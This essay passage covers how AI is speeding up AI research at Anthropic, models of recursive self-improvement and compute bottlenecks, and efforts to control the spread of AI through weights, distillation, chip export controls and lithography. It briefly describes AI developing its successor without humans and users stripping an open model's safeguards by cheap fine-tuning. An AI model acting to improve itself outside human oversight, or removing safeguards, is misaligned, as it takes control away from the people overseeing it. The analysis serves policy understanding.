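The argument depends on how much other work each line of code requires. If researchers once spent half their time coding, and each line still needed the same amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means researchers now do less other work per line, or the average line contributes less. A commenter on Kwa's post described the second possibility, saying their team could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

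Asking researchers directly is no more reliable. According to The State of AI, the median estimate in an Anthropic poll of 130 research staff was that an early version of the company's Mythos model raised their output about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked how the poll question was worded and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) separated gains in speed from gains in value in its own survey. People may use AI to quickly do extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which makes the gain in speed look larger than the gain in value.

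Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee it and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic has tried to measure the first of these across research tasks of every kind, and found that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

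IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction and a person only supervises. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but none was fully autonomous.

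The 26% is a share of work, as rated by the company's own product. The steep rise since February is more informative than the exact level, because a constant bias in the ratings would affect both months. But part of the rise may reflect a smaller improvement in Claude's abilities that moved many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks with the company, interviewed about fifteen of its staff and reviewed internal data on models, computing and staffing. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

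Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports results based mainly on an index that combines scores on many tests. METR estimates that the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that the company tunes its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do.

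METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing used to train the models, was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

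Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but in a private version of the same report it called it plausible that AI had more than doubled that speed.

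A doubling is also the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for dramatically accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold for acceleration, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

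### Longer tasks and harder judgements

METR also tracks the time horizon of publicly available models, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's earlier chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, which would make it eight times as long after a year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart with much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

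METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimates of how long they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

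A computer can check the answers to these tasks, so companies can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers automatically. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where this kind of training is easiest. METR's new tests also included some work that needs judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

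Automatic rewards are harder to use when success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The State of AI reports that Anthropic, in an account of its research, names choosing goals as a weakness of Claude's. Such a model can still speed up the people it works for if they set the direction and can check its work in less time than they would need to do it themselves.

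### From share to speed

AI can do a large share of the work without making the whole much faster, because the remaining work still takes time. Let p be the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and s the number of times faster it does that part. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The table gives the speed-up of the whole for different values.

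| Share AI takes over | AI works 5 times as fast | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.26 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 100 |

If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go at most 1.35 times as fast. If AI took over 90% of the working time, the limit would be ten times. AI that writes 90% of the code has taken over a much smaller share of the working time if researchers also spend their days planning, reading and waiting for results.

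Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system, which uses language models to write and test programs, had made one calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This cut total training time by only 1%, so the calculation must have taken up about 5% of that time before. The Next Web reports that human review became the source of delay at Anthropic once Claude was producing more code than people could easily check.

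The limit of 1.35 assumes that AI does nothing for the other 74% of the work. AI collaborates on most of that work, so METR's doubling doesn't contradict the limit. For the whole to run twice as fast, AI would have to speed up the other work by about half, cutting it from 74 hours in every hundred to 50.

The true gain in researchers' productivity may need to be much larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, reasons in three steps:

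1. Better models come from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double progress overall.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour must rise by the square of the gain, or four to nine times.
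3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Cotra notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic staff informally report. But the estimate is very sensitive to its starting point. If progress has sped up 1.4 times rather than two times, the second step gives a labour gain of only about two to three times. The estimate also assumes that Anthropic did not expand its computing power for experiments any faster than before.

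Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that assumption. When researchers can test more ideas, a company has good reason to give them more chips to test them on. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is not the same as compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

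If AI multiplies labour and the company multiplies research compute by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. AI's share of the acceleration then falls from 80% to 44%.

This is an inference from Anthropic's incentives, since the company has not published a history of its research computing. Chips are also scarce, and using more of them for research leaves fewer for training models and serving customers, so Anthropic may not have expanded research compute as much as the model implies. There is some evidence that researchers want more compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article, quotes an Anthropic researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

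### The software feedback loop

People still direct AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible further stage, called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor without human involvement. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has a simple model of AI improving its own software, which holds the number of chips fixed and assumes that AI does all the research. Better software then has the same effect as a larger research staff, because the same chips can run more AI researchers, or better ones. The important quantity is the return to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles.

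If r is 1, doubling the efficiency of the software requires as much new research as everyone has done so far. The next doubling requires twice as much new research, but there are now twice as many AI researchers, so it takes the same time. If r is above 1, the research force grows faster than the difficulty and each doubling takes less time. If r is below 1, each takes longer. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes twelve months.

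| Return, r | Length of fifth doubling | Time for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24 months | 87 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 7.6 months | 48 months |
| 2.0 | 3 months | 34 months |

This condition separates an AI system from nineteenth-century lathes, which could make more accurate lathes but did not design them. Even with r above 1, acceleration can't continue forever, because there must be some limit to how efficiently software can use a given chip.

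Nobody can measure r for AI research directly. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden of Forethought considered values from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on about 1.2. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated a return slightly below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision. The threshold is thus well inside the range of plausible values. The past data also come from a period when, unlike in the model, people did the research and computing power kept growing.

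In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reviewed each stage of the loop after METR's assessment. Better models had added much more research labour than Davidson expected, and that labour had produced more progress than some economists thought possible with scarce computing power. Each unit of research effort also seemed to yield slightly more improvement than before. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but still thinks whether progress would then keep accelerating "could go either way". Even without sustained acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

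### Does scarce computing power block the loop?

The simplest version of the model, in which twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, does not account for their experiments competing for the same chips. With Tadepalli's exponents and a fixed amount of research compute, ten times as much labour makes progress only 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it 12.6 times as fast. If r describes the return when labour and compute grow together, it would have to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to accelerate when only labour grows.

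Some economists think the constraint is much tighter. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing to test, extra researchers achieve nothing once all the chips are busy. Better software, though, reduces the computing each experiment needs, and better researchers may choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. But the benefits of some algorithms appear only in very large models, so small experiments might miss them.

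In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data on spending at four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. In one version of their analysis, it could do so readily. In another, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, it hardly could at all. Data from four companies were not enough to decide between the two.

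Davidson argues that Anthropic's doubling already rules out the strictest views, since labour grew faster while compute did not. If Tadepalli is right that the company also expanded its research compute, the doubling is much weaker evidence. Monthly figures for the computing Anthropic used in experiments would help greatly to resolve this. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing between improving models and safety work, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway.

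According to The Decoder, computing power is the only limit on the pace of progress in Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement. This limit could slow self-improvement without stopping it, since better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

### Chips and robots

If the software loop slows for lack of computing power, further growth depends on making more and better chips. AI already helps design them. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a learning system could arrange the components of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. Google has since used the system on several generations of its own AI chips, though some chip designers dispute how it compares with the best commercial software. AlphaEvolve later found a simpler version of an arithmetic circuit for one of these chips.

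A better chip design gets more computing out of each silicon wafer but doesn't increase the number of wafers. The factories that process them take years to build, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Those machines need lenses, lasers and other parts from hundreds of suppliers. A chip designed entirely by AI would still depend on this industry, much as Butler's steam engine depended on separate "breeders" for its parts. Building power plants and transmission lines adds further delays.

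Robots might eventually do the physical work. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots for more than twenty years. In 2025 the American company Figure announced a factory to make up to 12,000 humanoid robots a year and planned to use some of its robots on the production line. Neither company's robots can make a complete copy of themselves without people and purchased motors, bearings and chips, so they fail the NASA team's Fertility Test when judged as a self-contained unit.

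Growth in the number of robots also shows no sign of rapid self-reproduction. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in use in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier, a rate that doubles the number every eight years. Limited demand is probably part of the reason, as with machine tools before 1914, and robots that could do a wider range of work would find more buyers. But a robot factory still has to cut metal, wind motors and test joints, and there is a limit to how much better software can shorten those steps.

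### Organisations and people

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can adapt to it. They distinguish progress in AI from the slower work of building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Newsroom America reported that Kapoor was unsurprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

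Their argument is stronger for the use of AI in the wider economy than for research inside an AI company. A hospital that adopts a new model may have to retrain its staff, change its records and satisfy a regulator. An AI company has software engineers who want the newest tools and managers who can reorganise the work around them. At Anthropic, the share of research led by AI rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months. Even in an AI company, people still have to review the code and decide which results to trust. A company could save time by reviewing less, but it would risk missing serious mistakes.

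## Can the spread of advanced AI be controlled?

A company or government that wants to limit who has advanced AI can try to restrict a model's weights, the research methods behind it, the people who know those methods, access to the finished model, the chips that run it, or the machines that make the chips. Some of these are much easier to move than others. The weights of a large model fit on a portable drive, while a machine for printing the most advanced chips weighs 180 tons.

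### Weights

A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up about a terabyte. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy it in about 13 minutes. If the company limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, copying it takes more than eleven days, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND listed 38 ways to attack a developer and doubted that any company could yet keep out the most capable intelligence agencies.

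Many developers publish their models' weights. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the leading open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months.

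The lag looks longer on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 8 to 10 months on private ones and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, because a developer can tune a model to a public test. All these figures measure how far open models trail closed models that companies have released, so the lag behind unreleased models is longer.

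Governments have done little to control the weights of AI models. The United States planned to require licenses for exporting the most advanced unpublished weights, but dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. Nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded.

### Methods and people

Secrecy about methods can give a developer a lead of some months. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model to work through problems at length. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method. OpenAI had worked on the idea for longer than that, but once it showed that the idea worked, rivals knew what to look for. Companies now guard this kind of information more closely, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment to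 avoid speeding up other developers.

Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, much as Maudslay's workmen founded rival machine shops. California, where many AI companies are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements not to join a competitor. Few people now propose anything like Britain's old ban on the emigration of skilled workers. AI that can do research makes such a ban less useful, because a rival could get some of the same expertise from a model.

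### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model thousands or millions of questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The developer needs only an ordinary customer account and never sees the stronger model's weights.

In 2023 a Stanford team trained Alpaca, a small open model, on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. Gudibande and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that such copies picked up the original's style but little of its knowledge. Training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, known as distillation, works better when the answers include step-by-step reasoning and the weaker model already knows the subject. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 answers from its R1 model, and they became much better at mathematics.

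A company that sells access to its model can refuse customers, hide the model's reasoning and close suspicious accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like busy customers' accounts. Stricter limits would also inconvenience real customers.

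A company that sells access to a model keeps the weights, just as a company that sells hybrid seed keeps the parent lines. A distilled model is usually worse than the original, as the second generation of India's unapproved cotton was worse than the first. But the second generation still yielded more than ordinary seed, and a distilled model can also be well worth having.

### Chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though not consistently. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register moved sales of one powerful chip, Nvidia's H200, from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes rules tightened on 16 November, which require exporters to get a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil and bar Chinese companies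 from renting large numbers of chips they could not legally buy.

These changes respond to smuggling, middlemen in other countries, and remote access, the three ways around the controls that Senator Tim Scott listed at a hearing on 3 December (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Remote access, which lets a Chinese company train a model on chips in Malaysia, is new. A mill owner in Ghent could not operate a spinning machine that stayed in Manchester.

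Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

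Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company. McGuire writes that it ended 2023 with only $33 million in assets, then raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was officially Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was sending chips to China, and investigators have not yet established whether any went there, or how many.

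Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024. That range is too wide to show whether the controls mostly work. But buyers' efforts to smuggle and rent chips suggest that they can't get enough of similar quality at home.

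The proposed Chip Security Act would make exporters either fit chips with a way to check their location or submit to audits. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise ones. An owner who knew the date could borrow or move chips before the auditors came.

### Machines that print chips

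The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* argues that the United States must deny China both advanced chips and the means to manufacture them. Tennent made a similar point about machine tools in 1841. The most important of these means is lithography, which projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure is about

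k × wavelength / aperture

where the aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k depends on the process and can't fall below 0.25. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of them, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and usually have an aperture of 0.33. If k is 0.3, the smallest features are 43 nanometres for immersion DUV and 12 for EUV.

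A chipmaker can print finer patterns with a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times, with the patterns slightly offset. This takes longer and produces more faulty chips, but Chinese companies make their most advanced chips this way.

Only ASML makes commercial EUV machines. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes how lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second and heat it to about 200,000°C to produce the light. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) reports that each machine has more than 100,000 parts. If one of its mirrors were the size of Germany, the largest bump would be less than a millimetre high.

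Small defects in the mirrors add up. A good EUV mirror reflects about 70% of the light that reaches it, so after ten reflections less than 3% is left. If each mirror reflected 65%, only 1.3% would be left, and the machine would need a light source twice as strong to work at the same speed. Anyone copying the machine therefore has to match the light source, the mirrors and everything else at once. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and even with help from suppliers such as the German lens maker Zeiss, the technology did not produce commercial chips until 2019.

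ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. In 2018, the United States began pressing the Dutch government to block such sales. Dutch rules also restrict some advanced DUV machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American controls to more kinds of chip-making equipment.

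The main gap in export controls is in deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. China has about 343 immersion DUV machines for advanced chipmaking, and foreign companies still service many of them (Chiu, *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, 2026). CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) considers these older machines a greater threat than any Chinese extreme ultraviolet (EUV) prototype. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* recommends limiting servicing and basing controls on what a machine can do, regardless of the buyer's stated purpose.

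A bill called the MATCH Act would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to China, and the Senate's version would also ban servicing them there. The Dutch government opposes the bill, partly because China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue. McGuire expects Congress to pass it by the end of the year, but IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) quotes a senator who thinks the bill may have to wait.

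### China's own lithography machines

China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in 2026. The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) identifies the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that absorbed teams from older lithography firms. The table compares China's progress with ASML's and is based mainly on Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

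| | ASML | China |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines a year | About 130 | About 5 in 2026; 20 planned for 2027 |
| Comparable immersion model | Current machines | An ASML machine of 2008 |
| Power of EUV light source | About 600 watts | About 100 watts in one laboratory |
| First EUV prototype | 2001 | 2025 |
| First chips from EUV | 2019 | Official target 2028; some insiders expect 2030 |

The Chinese DUV machines are still being tested. Nobody has published their speed or the share of their chips that are usable, and many critical parts come from Japan. The *Financial Times* has reported that the main model uses Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML (Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). Dependence on foreign parts is a weakness the machines share with the Russian machine tools that rely on foreign controllers.

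According to Reuters, former ASML engineers built China's EUV prototype in Shenzhen by copying ASML's design, using parts salvaged from old machines and bought through middlemen. Recruits worked under false names, and some received signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while cameras film their desks. Reuters' sources said the project would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans, which suggests that tacit knowledge matters as much here as it did for spinning mules. The prototype was producing EUV light by late 2025 but had not made a working chip.

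Later announcements leave the timetable uncertain. A senior Huawei executive confirmed in October that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). That month the start-up Langdao Silex promised to commercialise its own EUV light source within three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that 90% of the source's components are Chinese and that it produces 15 watts. ASML's source is 40 times as powerful. Experts interviewed for Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubt that China can build a commercially viable machine within ten years, and suspect that such announcements are partly meant to persuade other governments that export controls are pointless.

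### Deny, delay or adapt

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the best-known case for nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want governments to track advanced chips as they track the material for nuclear bombs, protect the weights of the most capable models from theft, and require safeguards against misuse. These measures are aimed mainly at terrorists and rogue states. To restrain great powers, they rely more on deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage a rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI. Their nonproliferation policy could therefore succeed even if China built its own advanced AI, as long as China also wanted to keep it from terrorists.

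The falling cost of AI makes this harder. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose a group can afford only 1/k of what a capability costs when it first appears. If the cost keeps falling at that rate, the group must wait

ln k / ln 13 years

A group with a tenth of the money waits about 11 months, and one with a hundredth waits 22 months. The rate at which costs fall varies widely between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one analysis in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. A group with a hundredth of the money would wait 17 months at the first rate and nearly four years at the second. These are the costs of running models, and the group would still need weights or paid access.

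Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at CSET, starts from the same trend in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). As a dangerous capability takes less computing, a government trying to contain it would have to watch ever smaller computers and more people. Toner proposes preparing defences while the capability still takes a lot of computing, a period she calls an "adaptation buffer". For instance, if a new model is good at finding software flaws, its developer could let software companies use it to find and repair flaws before others have a similar model.

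The disagreement depends largely on whether defenders can act quickly enough. A software company can often repair a flaw in weeks, but hospitals may take years to replace old equipment, and a country may need even longer to prepare for an engineered disease. A buffer of eleven months might be enough for the software company but far too short for the hospitals or the country. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that governments should try to lengthen the buffer because some defences are slow. Toner's proposal also depends on developers or governments recognising a dangerous capability soon after it appears.

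Advocates of open weights value wide access in itself. Researchers can examine an open model, small companies can adapt it, and no supplier can cut them off. Huang told the senators that open models help researchers improve AI's safety and security, though Nvidia also gains when more people run models on its chips. Advocates also argue that critics should count only the marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models and other tools. The main counterargument is that users can remove an open model's safeguards. Lermen and colleagues did this to a large Meta model in 2023 for less than $200.

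In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to arrive gradually, argue for societal resilience. They call nonproliferation fragile because one leak can defeat it, and they worry that it would concentrate AI in a few companies whose failures would then affect everyone. They would put more effort into defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as better software security and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. This approach makes sense for threats that defenders can block at some later step, but it is weaker against an attack that is cheap to carry out and very expensive to defend against.

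These positions are more compatible than they sound. Protecting unreleased weights gives defenders more time, and stronger defences limit the damage when protection fails. The positions conflict most directly over whether a developer should publish the weights of a highly capable model, because publication can't be reversed.

### Do followers catch up?

If the thesis is right, AI that can do AI research will spread faster. Such AI does help followers, because a laboratory with few experienced researchers can use an open model to write code and run experiments.

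But the leader has the same kind of help, and usually a better version. An AI company can use its newest model in its own research for months before selling access to it, and it doesn't have to sell access at all. Suppose a follower is six months behind at the old pace of research. The leader's AI then makes its research twice as fast, while the follower's weaker AI makes its research 1.5 times as fast. Over the next year, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 24 months at the old pace, and the follower makes 18 months' worth. The gap has grown from six months of progress to twelve, and the follower needs eight months at its new pace to reach the point where the leader is now.

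Now suppose the follower gets equally good AI by theft or distillation. Both then work twice as fast, and the gap stays at six months of progress at the old pace. The follower now makes up that gap in three months, so the time lag halves even though the follower is no closer in ability. A short lag can therefore accompany a large difference in what two models can do, especially when progress is fast.

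Epoch's lags of three and four months were measured over different periods and don't show a clear trend. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead because they have more user feedback to train on. Leaders also have far more money for chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. On this evidence, AI research by AI seems at least as likely to widen the leader's advantage as to spread it to others, unless the leader publishes or loses control of its weights.

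### Motors or seeds

AI depends on chips, much as the 3D printer designed by Bowyer's team depended on motors it could not print. This makes AI more like that printer than like a seed, which needs no manufactured parts to grow. Chips are a much better point of control than the motors were, because anyone could buy the motors, while only a few factories can make the best AI chips, and all of them depend on one company, ASML.

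The comparison holds best for training and running the newest models. AI abilities that are a year or so old spread more like seeds. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models. Hundreds of millions of suitable computers already exist, much as Brazilian farmers already had land, and anyone with one can copy such a model and run it without buying a restricted chip.

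AI still differs from the soybeans in one important way. A small computer can run an old model, but running it won't necessarily produce a better one. Developing a new frontier model still takes experiments on many chips, so controls on chips can slow the development of new capabilities much better than they can stop people from using existing ones.

### Would a ban build the rival's industry?

China wanted to make its own lithography machines before the current export controls, which critics expect to create Chinese machine builders, just as some British MPs thought their country's ban on machinery exports had created foreign ones. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* quotes the roadmap for Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from the 2010s, which set targets of domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. China missed the first target by more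 than a year, even with the added incentive of export controls.

The controls may still have brought Chinese toolmakers customers they had lacked. A chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its production on an untested machine. Chinese factories bought 35% of their equipment from domestic makers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware, although subsidies and official purchasing targets also contributed to the rise. But a ban can create demand for a domestic machine without making it much easier to build. Lithography faced some of the tightest controls, yet its domestic share was 18%, the lowest of the equipment types reported.

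In *Lithography War*, the pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein (2026) argues that if a ban on servicing forced ASML to abandon its machines in China, local engineers would be free to take them apart and learn from the data they generate. The engineer would rather let China keep buying some DUV machines, so that no domestic rival could find a market. Gladstone made a similar argument when he said that free exports would win back trade from Belgian machine makers. Chiu, by contrast, argues that continued servicing speeds up the development of China's own machines.

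Reuters' account of the Shenzhen project slightly weakens the engineer's argument, because China is already dismantling ASML parts without a servicing ban. But Chinese engineers could learn more from hundreds of complete machines and their operating data than from a few salvaged parts. A servicing ban would probably reduce China's output of advanced chips within a few years, as machines broke down. It would also make Chinese toolmakers' work more urgent and perhaps easier. The ban would benefit the United States only if the years when China is short of chips turn out to matter more than the years after it has its own machines.
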